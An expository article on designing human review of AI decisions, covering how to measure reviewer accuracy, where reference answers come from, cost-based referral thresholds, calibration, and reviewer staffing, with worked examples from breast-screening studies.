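An operator who will show reviewers the AI's suggestions should measure the reviewers with those suggestions on the screen. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

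| Help | Human accuracy, all items | Human accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Question split up by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With Gemini's help, average accuracy rose by 2 points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Someone tracking only the average would have missed this. Offering alternatives did not prevent the problem. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one just 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred.

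This comparison has several weaknesses. The conditions ran as separate Prolific studies with no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assisting models could not search the web, although the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets. The raters were not specialists. Some reference answers are also doubtful. For example, one label in a dataset about sabotage by AI agents seems to record whether the agent succeeded in its hidden task, when the question was whether it had behaved suspiciously. Still, corrections fell by about 15 points with both kinds of help, and differences in recruitment probably do not explain all of that fall.

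Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes in their own data handling that others could easily repeat. On one dataset, the unassisted condition had about 7 answers per question because it included older data, while the assisted conditions had about 3. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the older data. On CulturalBench, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but only 0.08% of the answers in the condition where Gemini split up the question.

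On CulturalBench, unassisted panels of three were right on 71.0% of items, while single raters were right on 60.2%. An operator that tests panels but then gives each case to one person will therefore start with a value of *h* that is too high.

### Where the right answers come from

For all these measurements, operators need a correct answer for each case from a source other than the reviewer being tested. In everyday operation, the reviewer's decision is often the only label a referred case gets. Operators can obtain better answers from experts, several independent reviewers, or later outcomes.

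In expert adjudication, one or more specialists decide the case again, usually with more time or evidence. They should not see the reviewer's or the AI's answer first, because it could sway them. Experts also make mistakes, and these distort the most important figure here, the reviewer's accuracy where the AI is wrong, more than they distort other figures. Shi and colleagues required reference labels to be at least 90% accurate, but the following invented example shows that even 95% can be too low.

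Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the experts are wrong on a random 5% of them. The AI and the experts then disagree on 140 cases, with the AI wrong on 95 and the experts wrong on 45. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will agree with the experts on 70% of the 95 cases but only 30% of the 45, or 80 cases in all. The reviewer's measured score for correcting the AI is therefore 57% instead of 70%. Rechecking the 140 disagreements would remove most of this distortion with modest effort. It would miss cases where the experts and the AI made the same mistake, as well as errors that experts and reviewers share because they had the same training.

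If no expert is available, several reviewers can judge the same cases independently. The simplest method takes the majority answer as the truth. A statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 also estimates how often each reviewer is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, it estimates two rates for each reviewer: how often they say "yes" when the true answer is yes, and how often they say "yes" when it is no. It also estimates the share of cases for which the true answer is yes.

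With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns. The reviewers can answer a case in eight patterns (yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no and so on), and because the pattern frequencies add up to 100%, the data supply seven independent numbers. With two reviewers, there would be five unknowns and only three numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three or more reviewers are enough if each reviewer's answers carry some information and their errors are independent given the truth.

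*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual way to fit the model. The software starts with a guess at the reviewers' error rates and uses it to calculate the probability of each possible answer for every case. It then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

The benefit over a majority vote depends on how much the reviewers differ. In a simulation with three labels per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the Dawid-Skene model recovered 88.2% of the correct labels, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. Two of the twelve simulated annotators were adversarial (wrong more often than chance). Without them, the advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points, which is probably closer to what a team of trained reviewers would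 see.

The model's weakest assumption for referred cases is that reviewers make mistakes independently. If a case is misleading, most reviewers may make the same mistake, and the model will then estimate that the wrong answer is correct. An extension called GLAD estimates each case's difficulty as well as each reviewer's ability, but it still infers the correct answers from the same reviews. Adding the AI as an extra reviewer does not solve the problem either, because its errors overlap with those of people. The model also assumes that every case has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested it on safety ratings, where people can reasonably disagree, and found that it treated legitimate minority views as incompetence.

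### Cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later

Later events can show that both the reviewers and the experts were wrong. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used later events to judge arbitration in the NHS, Britain's public health service. Two people normally read each NHS mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. At one of the study's two London centres, arbitration settles disagreements between the readers, while at the other it covers every case that either reader wants to recall.

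The researchers took past mammograms from 45,602 women and compared the original pair of readers with the first reader plus an AI system from Google. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the two arrangements sent to arbitration. In cases from the AI arrangement, they saw the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

A woman counted as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. This includes cancers found through that screening (screen-detected), because of symptoms before the next one (interval), or at the next screening three years later (next-round). The table shows how arbitration changed the results when the AI was the second reader. Before arbitration, a recall by the first reader or the AI counts as a recall.

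| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (women without cancer who are not recalled) | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Screen-detected cancers recalled | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers recalled | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers recalled | 34.0% | 8.1% |

By these percentages, arbitration prevented the recall of about 3,900 women without cancer and about 117 women with cancer. The pairs rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They also overruled its recalls of 93 women with cancer, of whom 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers.

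Overall accuracy is a very poor measure of reviewers when the condition they are looking for is rare. Nearly all the arbitrated cases (8,148 of 8,732) were negative, so a pair that recalled nobody would have been right 93% of the time. The pairs were right in 96% of their decisions to overrule the AI. But the AI had recalled only about 105 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the pairs dismissed 80 of them.

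Whether those 80 dismissals count as correct depends on the reference answer. The original screening had not led to a diagnosis for these women, so the pairs would have been right to dismiss the AI's recall if measured against the original decision. Only the follow-up shows that the dismissals were errors.

The follow-up can also overstate the reviewers' errors. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had not marked it correctly. The AI was right that these women would be diagnosed with cancer, but a pair of reviewers who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area had not misread it. In the other 48 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer in 24, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in 4. Some of the tumours diagnosed years later may also have been invisible, or absent, at the time of the mammogram.

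The pairs had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not use, for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about 50% of all the cases arbitrated with AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some recalls because they saw no change since the previous screening, and that readers could not always see why the AI had recommended a recall.

After arbitration, the two arrangements performed almost equally. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who were recalled, was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI's ability to flag some cancers years earlier had almost no effect on the final decisions. The main benefit was a lower workload. The AI replaced half of the initial human readings, although arbitrations rose by 53%. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time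 fell by about 40%.

Outcomes are an imperfect source of right answers because they arrive slowly, and the AI or the reviewers may have changed by then. Outcomes can also depend on earlier human decisions. In this study, the original readers have a sensitivity of 100% for screen-detected cancers before arbitration, because a cancer counted as screen-detected only if one of them had recalled the woman. In other fields, the decision can prevent the outcome from being observed. For example, a bank that declines a payment never learns whether it was fraudulent (the selective labels problem).

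### When there are few decisions to learn from

The number of cases an operator needs depends mainly on how small a gain it has to detect. In the low-confidence group of the 10,000-case example, with independent errors, the reviewer corrects the AI on 30% of cases and changes a right answer to a wrong one on 15%, a net gain of 15 points. With about 75 cases whose answers are known, the 95% margin of error is as large as that gain. In the medium-confidence group, the shares are 13.2% and 10.2%, a net gain of 3 points, and it takes about 1,000 cases to bring the margin down to that size. A test that would usually detect the gain needs about twice as many cases in each group. Few teams can test each reviewer on that many cases.

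*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that gets more out of the data by training one model on the whole team's past decisions to predict reviewer error. Each training example contains the details of a case, the identity of the reviewer who decided it, and whether the decision was right. For a new case, the model estimates each reviewer's probability of being right, and a separate program then assigns the cases within the reviewers' workload limits. The shared model can learn from everyone's decisions which cases are generally difficult, while still allowing for differences between reviewers. It needs only one past decision per case, whereas earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every reviewer had judged every case.

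Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts and about 2,900 past decisions for each. They mainly compared it with a method that trains a separate model for each analyst. DeCCaF had clearly lower error costs in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one scenario, with the cost of a missed fraud set at 1, errors cost 3.40 per 100 cases with DeCCaF, 3.63 with separate models and 4.0 when cases went to analysts at random. Both methods did worse with less training data.

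When a false alarm cost only about 1% as much as a missed fraud, the error model's estimates ranked the analysts' right and wrong decisions worse than chance. A likely reason is that each analyst in these scenarios missed only about nine frauds in 2,900 decisions (0.3%), which gave the model very little to learn from. Missed frauds were nevertheless by far the most expensive mistakes. The same difficulty would affect any real team whose most serious errors are rare.

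The method also depends on conditions that many workplaces don't meet:

- The right answer must be known for each past case, from a source other than the reviewer.
- In the experiment, past cases had gone to analysts at random, unlike the referred purchases in the example from Leitão and colleagues. A model trained only on referred cases has little basis for predicting how reviewers would do on the ones the AI now keeps, which an operator needs to know before raising the referral rate.
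- The errors must follow a pattern in the recorded details of the case. The simulated analysts' errors did so by design, whereas a real analyst may also err because of tiredness or a distraction that no database records.

Other methods try to work with even less data. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that infers a reviewer's pattern of errors from a handful of examples, each with the case, the right answer and the reviewer's answer. This could suit new staff, although a handful of examples is unlikely to include a rare mistake. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead learns how accurate the reviewers are while the system is running, from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases.

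Alves and colleagues recommend regularly giving each reviewer some randomly selected cases. These provide unbiased data for retraining the model as people's behaviour changes, and they make comparisons between reviewers fairer. If a system sends its hardest cases to its best reviewer, that reviewer's accuracy will fall, and a manager who looks only at the averages may conclude that the reviewer has got worse.

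## Setting thresholds from the costs of error and review

If an operator has enough reviewers, a case should go to one when the errors a review prevents cost more than the review. With *h* and *m* as before, and the same cost for every error, the rule is:

refer if (*h* − *m*) × cost of an error > cost of a review

A review therefore pays only if an error costs more than 1 / (*h* − *m*) reviews. For the three confidence groups in the 10,000-case example, the break-even points are:

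| AI's confidence | Break-even cost of an error, this reviewer | Break-even cost of an error, perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 7 reviews | 2.5 reviews |
| Medium | about 33 reviews | about 7 reviews |
| High | review never pays | 50 reviews |

Every break-even point is lower with a perfect reviewer, so an operator who assumes the reviewer is perfect refers too many cases. The next table shows the total daily cost of errors and reviews with the real reviewer, in units of the cost of one review.

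| Cases referred | If an error costs 20 reviews | If an error costs 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,800 | 50,400 |
| Low | 14,800 | 42,400 |
| Low and medium | 15,600 | 40,800 |
| All | 26,800 | 60,400 |

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the operator should refer only the low group, but an operator who assumes that reviewers are perfect would also refer the medium group. If an error costs as much as 60 reviews, the operator who makes that assumption would refer everything and expect a daily cost equal to 10,000 reviews. The actual cost would equal 60,400 reviews, which is more than the system would cost with no reviewers.

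*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) states the rule as a confidence threshold. A case goes to review only if the AI's confidence is below 1 − (reviewer's error rate) − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 95% with a perfect reviewer and 85% with one who is wrong 10% of the time.

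Some errors in a document can do more harm than others. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of text with an amount of 1,250.00 that the software reads as 12,500.00. A company that processes invoices would need a higher threshold for amounts than for descriptions.

### The value of reviewing one case

Muric and Minton choose two thresholds by optimisation. The operator supplies the AI's probability of "yes" for each case, a measure of performance and a maximum number of reviews. A search then finds the pair of thresholds that performs best within that limit.

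If *p* is the probability of "yes", the AI's more probable answer is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). A perfect reviewer removes this risk, so each review prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average. This is 0.5 for a case at 50%, and 0.1 for a case at 10% or 90%. To maximise accuracy with a limited number of reviews, the operator should refer the cases closest to 50%. Each further review then prevents fewer errors, because the AI was less likely to be wrong on that case.

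The best band for review moves if the operator is maximising F1, which does not count correct "no" answers. The best automatic cut-off is then half the highest F1 score the classifier can reach. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 40%, and the most valuable reviews are no longer centred on 50%.

Muric and Minton's main formula for the objective counts only the positive cases that the system correctly identifies, so an operator could maximise it without any reviews by answering "yes" to every case. Their alternative, the total number of correct decisions, avoids this problem.

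Muric and Minton estimated that their record-matching software would achieve an F1 score above 0.985 if people reviewed fewer than 3% of pairs. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated the score from the software's own probabilities, assuming those were calibrated. If the software was overconfident, this method would inflate the estimate.

If the reviewer is wrong with probability *e* on every case, the value of a review falls from min(*p*, 1 − *p*) to min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − *e*. With *e* at 10%, reviewing cases with *p* = 95% adds 5 errors per 100 reviews, whereas a perfect reviewer would remove 5.

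If the reviewer's accuracy varies between cases, the cases where the AI's chance of being right is closest to 50% may not be the best ones to review. Suppose the reviewer is right on 60% of the cases where the AI has a 50% chance of being right, and on 90% of those where it has a 75% chance. Review raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in the harder group and 15 in the easier one, so the reviewer should take the easier cases first.

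### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Unequal costs change the automatic decision as well as the decision to refer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard cut-off for an AI working alone, which is to answer "yes" if the probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

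In their study of river temperatures, Yu and colleagues used illustrative costs, setting a missed day of dangerously warm water at 100 times the cost of a review and a false alarm at 3 times. These costs put the automatic cut-off at a probability of 3/103, or 2.9%, which is also where a review by a perfect reviewer is worth most.

Yu and colleagues charge a reviewer's mistake at the same price as the AI's. The expected cost of referring a case is:

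cost of a review + (1 − *h*) × [*p* × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm]

The operator refers a case if the expected cost of referring it is lower than the expected cost of the best automatic answer. These costs give the thresholds below if the reviewer is equally accurate on dangerous and safe days.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Automatic "no" below | Automatic "yes" above |
|---|---|---|
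| 100% | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 23.6% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

Reviewer error moves the upper threshold much more than the lower one. If the chance of dangerous water is 50%, an automatic warning costs 1.5 on average, because half the warnings are false alarms at 3 each. Sending the case to a reviewer who is 90% accurate costs about 6.2, of which 5 comes from the chance of missing a dangerous day. A reviewer who rarely misses danger but often raises false alarms would justify a wider referral band, so the operator needs to know both error rates.

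Yu and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who was right 70% of the time. A policy that assumed a perfect reviewer referred 44.0% of days, and its cost equalled that of 1.99 reviews per day. When the policy used the reviewer's true accuracy, it referred 36.8% of days and its cost fell to that of 1.56 reviews per day.

Both versions did much worse than a system with no reviewers and a well-placed cut-off, which cost 0.60 a day. The referral policies kept the automatic cut-off at 50%, where the AI alone cost about 2.6. Much of the apparent benefit of review therefore came from correcting a bad cut-off, which an operator can do without reviewers. With a perfect reviewer, the best policy tested cost 0.42, so the reviews themselves saved at most 0.18.

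### What miscalibration does to the thresholds

In the earlier example, with a perfect reviewer and an error that costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 95%. An overconfident AI that reports 97% confidence when it is right 90% of the time will keep cases it should refer. Errors on those cases cost an average of two reviews per case, while referring each case would have cost only one. An underconfident AI wastes reviews on cases it would have got right.

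The problem is worst when misses are very costly, because the threshold then depends on very small probabilities. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the AI's risk of error from six groups of signals, including disagreement between models. It was trained on 1,195 days with about 98 errors, and had to distinguish risks just above 1% from those just below. It ranked errors slightly better than the AI's own confidence did, but using it led to more referrals than using confidence (44.0% of days against 31.0%) and a higher cost (0.57 against 0.42).

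The result reversed with a deliberately overconfident AI. Referring cases by the AI's own confidence cost 1.48 per day, compared with 0.57 when the separate model was used. Most of that model's advantage over uncalibrated scores seems to come from recalibration. Across 12 other classifiers, a simple correction of the confidence scores, fitted separately to "yes" and "no" answers, did about as well as the full set of signals. An operator should probably try that correction before building anything more complicated.

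A model that is well calibrated on average can still be unreliable for rare conditions. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The probability that the main model scored a random patient with a condition above one without it was 0.739 over all cases. It fell to 0.705 on the cases the model kept after referring the uncertain ones, averaged over different referral rates.

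Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration on the rarer answer, usually "yes", but a perfectly calibrated model could also do badly on their measure of it. For one group of upper respiratory diseases, the model's probabilities were off by only 0.7 points overall but by 92 points among patients who had the disease, which means it gave those patients an average probability of about 8%. If 8% of a group are ill and a model gives each member a probability of 8%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a 90% confidence threshold still clears everyone who is ill, because the model is 92% confident in "no". Recalibration would not help these patients. An automatic "no" should require a lower probability of disease, set according to how harmful it would be to miss the disease.

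### Weighing missed cancers against false recalls

Medicine has no agreed figure for how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses a weight that earlier researchers inferred from American radiologists' decisions. If experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between the two errors, their decisions imply that one missed cancer is as bad as 162 false recalls. The paper evaluates AI that clears low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In a Norwegian dataset, the expected benefit of screening fell as the AI cleared more women. That calculation doesn't count the radiologists' saved time as a benefit.

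In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that scores breast cancer risk, to 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution. Radiologists had read all of them, and 864 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. They compared two thresholds, one that clears 36% of mammograms and one that clears 75%. The table splits the mammograms cleared at the 75% threshold into those the stricter threshold also clears and those it would leave to radiologists.

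| | Lowest-risk 36% | Next 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 41,127 | 44,093 |
| Cancers the AI would clear | 49 | 174 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists also missed | 19 | 63 |
| Radiologists' false recalls | 2,444 | 3,359 |
| Value of one reading, in false recalls avoided | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Same, if radiologists were perfect | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows apply the weight of 162 false recalls per cancer. In the lowest-risk group, the radiologists found 30 cancers that the AI would have cleared, worth 4,860 false recalls, but made 2,444 false recalls. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 2,416 false recalls, or 0.06 per mammogram read. If a reading costs a tenth as much as a false recall, that benefit is less than the cost of reading, so the AI should clear this group and radiologists should read the next one. An operator who assumed that radiologists make no errors would have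 them read both groups.

If accuracy were the only criterion, the radiologists should read neither group, because they made 5,885 mistakes across the two groups and the AI would have made 223. Only the serious harm of missing a cancer justifies the reviews.

Bernstein and colleagues object that weights such as 162 are hard to define and to defend, economically or ethically. They suggest choosing a threshold at which the whole system misses no more cancers than before. Their 36% setting meets that target only if a smaller workload helps radiologists find cancers they had missed. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the mammograms they would still read, and Bernstein and colleagues assume, for illustration, that radiologists would now find 30% of these. If the radiologists found none of them, the system would miss 30 more cancers than before.

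### Thresholds from a required accuracy

An operator can also set thresholds without assigning costs to errors, by requiring a minimum sensitivity and specificity. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues did this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), using past mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI, made by Vara, used two thresholds. It cleared women who scored below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one as suspicious. For the rest, a radiologist's original decision stood.

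They set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of normal mammograms scored below it. On the tuning data, this pair gave the best sensitivity without losing specificity compared with a single radiologist. They then tested it on 82,851 mammograms from two other screening sites. The table shows the chosen pair and some alternatives.

| Cancers above lower threshold / normals below upper threshold | Mammograms correctly cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
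|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 95% / 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 97% / 98% (chosen) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% / 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% / 97% | 44.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% |

When the AI decided every case alone, it did worse than the radiologist on both measures, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. Dividing the cases between them improved both measures. The table also shows that the best pair depends on the site. At the new sites, the 98%/98% pair found more cancers than the chosen pair and still recalled fewer healthy women than the radiologists did.

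Leibig and colleagues simulated all of this, assuming that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. Their data contained only cancers that the original screening had found, so the simulation could not measure whether the AI would have detected cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The same approach in routine screening

Twelve German screening sites used a later version of the system in the PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The developers used past German data to set the thresholds so that the AI would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and flag about 1.5% as highly suspicious.

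In PRAIM, the AI provided support rather than triage, in the sense used earlier. It made no final decisions, and two radiologists remained responsible for every mammogram, including those tagged as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had flagged it, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The researchers compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software with women for whom neither did. After statistical adjustment:

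| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Invasive cancers found | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the difference in recalls was not statistically significant. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinomas in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Some women with these carcinomas may have received treatment they did not need, so counting every cancer found as equally valuable could overstate the benefit. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant by itself.

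The radiologists' results for the "normal" group suggest how much review adds there. In the AI arm, the AI tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one cancer per 7,700 mammograms, with 94 false recalls per cancer. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, a single reader would need about 84 hours to find each cancer. These figures exclude any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed, and the radiologists may have been less watchful because they could see the tag.

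Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. This is the closest thing in PRAIM to a test of referral, but it was calculated afterwards from a system in which people read every mammogram.

The comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged normal with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. The researchers discovered this during the study and replaced their planned analysis with one that adjusted for the AI's prediction and the radiologists who read each mammogram. Before adjustment,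 the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

### Referring part of a case

The cost rule described so far refers whole cases to reviewers. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) instead have an AI assess every part of a case and ask people only about the parts where their judgement adds most. They tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A statistical model then combined these scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the average score the reviewers had given.

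For a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is the product of two quantities:

- how much the human judgement varies in ways that the AI's scores cannot predict
- how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final score (the square of its coefficient in the model)

A large gap between human and AI scores is not enough to justify a review. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the operator can subtract two points without consulting a reviewer. In the experiment, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement did clearly worse than choosing by the product.

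With scores from GPT-5-mini alone, the predictions missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten (0.481). The three aspects were rigour of the evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a conference could have used a fixed list and done equally well.

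Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers about selected aspects. The same reviews supplied the scores that the system had to predict, which makes the results look better than they would in use. When the judgements came from one reviewer and the system predicted the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement over AI alone that all ten gave. The experiment does not show how much time reviewers would save, since they would still have to read the paper.

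The method also never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so human judgements on it hardly varied, and a rule based on variation could not show its importance. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects, regardless of the formula's result. In their tests, reserving a question for ethics required one extra human judgement per paper and left the accuracy of the predictions almost unchanged.

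## Fitting the referral rate to the reviewers available

A threshold based on costs can be applied only if a reviewer is free for every case it refers. Many operators have a fixed team of reviewers, whose size limits the referral rate regardless of the costs of error.

A breast-screening clinic in Hungary tightened its AI's threshold to suit its workload capacity. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe how the clinic's four sites used the AI as an extra check. Two radiologists read every mammogram without the AI. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, another radiologist reviewed it, with the suspicious areas marked. In the larger of two pilots, the AI flagged 11.2% of mammograms. The project team tightened the threshold before everyday use began, and the AI then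 flagged 7.4%. The number of extra cancers found fell from 1.4 to 0.7 per 1,000 women.

Ng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in live use with a stricter threshold still:

| | Pilot | Live use | Live use, stricter threshold (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 9,112 | 15,953 | 15,953 |
| Mammograms flagged for review | 1,024 | 1,186 | 457 |
| Extra cancers found | 13 | 11 | 10 |
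| Flagged mammograms per extra cancer | 79 | 108 | 46 |

The tighter threshold probably caused only a small part of the fall from 1.4 to 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women. On the pilot's mammograms, the strictest threshold would still have found 11 of the 13 cancers, or 1.2 per 1,000. The live threshold lay between that one and the pilot's, so the change in threshold can explain a drop of about 0.2 at most. The phases also differed in other ways. One site supplied 63% of the mammograms in the pilot but only 30% in live use, and the number of radiologists reviewing each flagged mammogram fell from three to one. With only 13 cancers in the pilot and 11 in live use, chance could also account for much of the difference.

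The last two columns make a fairer comparison because they cover the same women. In live use, reviewing the 729 mammograms that only the looser threshold flagged led to one cancer diagnosis and the recall of 23 women who were not diagnosed with cancer. A clinic short of radiologists could reasonably choose the stricter threshold, although one more or one fewer cancer would change the calculation considerably. Several of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, the company that made the AI.

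### How many cases a team can decide

An operator can calculate review capacity from the rota:

review capacity = number of reviewers × working time / time per case

Suppose the system with 10,000 cases a day has 20 reviewers, who each spend 6 hours a day on reviews and take 5 minutes per case. Together they can decide 20 × 360 / 5 = 1,440 cases a day. If the operator plans to use 85% of that capacity, the system can refer about 1,220 cases a day, a referral rate of 12%.

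These reviewers could decide all 1,000 low-confidence cases and about 220 of the medium-confidence ones. At the error rates given earlier, they would prevent about 157 mistakes a day. Referring every case in both groups would prevent 210 but would take 49 reviewers at the same utilisation. The 29 additional reviewers would each prevent an average of fewer than two mistakes a day, compared with nearly eight for each of the first 20. Hiring them makes sense only if a mistake costs more than about 33 reviews, the break-even figure for the medium group.

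Fixed staffing also means that the downside of an extra review depends on how busy the reviewers are. If they are on duty anyway and have time to spare, the review adds almost nothing to the operator's costs. Once they are fully occupied, each case sent to them displaces or delays another, and the benefit of reviewing that other case is lost or reduced.

The operator should measure review time on referred cases, which may take longer than average. If these reviewers needed 6 minutes per case instead of 5, they could review 1,200 cases a day, and a plan to refer 1,220 would exceed their capacity.

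### Why waits grow near full capacity

A team that could decide 1,440 cases a day would fall behind if it received 1,440 a day, because cases arrive unevenly. Reviewers who are idle at ten o'clock cannot use that time to decide cases that arrive at three.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how quickly the wait grows. For one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait before a review starts is:

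average wait = average time per case × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is utilisation, the share of review capacity in use, and 1 − *u* is the spare capacity. Near full capacity, *u* hardly changes but 1 − *u* shrinks towards zero. Going from 90% to 95% utilisation halves the spare capacity and roughly doubles the wait. The table shows the wait for cases that take 5 minutes on average, and the equivalent figures for 20 reviewers who share one queue.

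| Utilisation | One reviewer | 20 reviewers, one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | under 1 second |
| 85% | 28 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | over 8 hours | 24 minutes |

At 85% utilisation, cases wait 40 seconds on average when the 20 reviewers share a queue. If each reviewer had a personal list, the average wait would be 28 minutes, because some reviewers would be idle while others had a backlog. A team that divides its work by language or speciality loses part of the benefit of sharing.

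The 85% is a planning assumption that operators can change. By the table, 20 reviewers could run at 95% and keep the average wait under 4 minutes, but the formula assumes that the average arrival rate stays constant and every reviewer is at work, so real operators need slack for busy hours and sick leave. A hospital that can leave cases until the next morning can plan closer to full capacity than a bank that has to approve a payment while the customer waits. No operator can plan above 100% for long. If 1,500 cases a day go to a team that can decide 1,440, the backlog grows by 60 every day.

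### Fixed thresholds, quotas and moving thresholds

With a fixed threshold, the AI applies the same standard to every case, so the reviewers' workload depends on how many cases arrive and how difficult they are. With a daily quota, reviewers receive the same number of cases each day, so the standard varies. The table compares a threshold that refers 12% of cases with a quota of 1,200 cases a day, assuming the mix of cases stays the same.

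| Cases that day | Fixed threshold: cases referred | Fixed threshold: utilisation | Quota: referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 960 | 67% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 83% | 12% |
| 12,000 | 1,440 | 100% | 10% |
| 15,000 | 1,800 | 125% | 8% |

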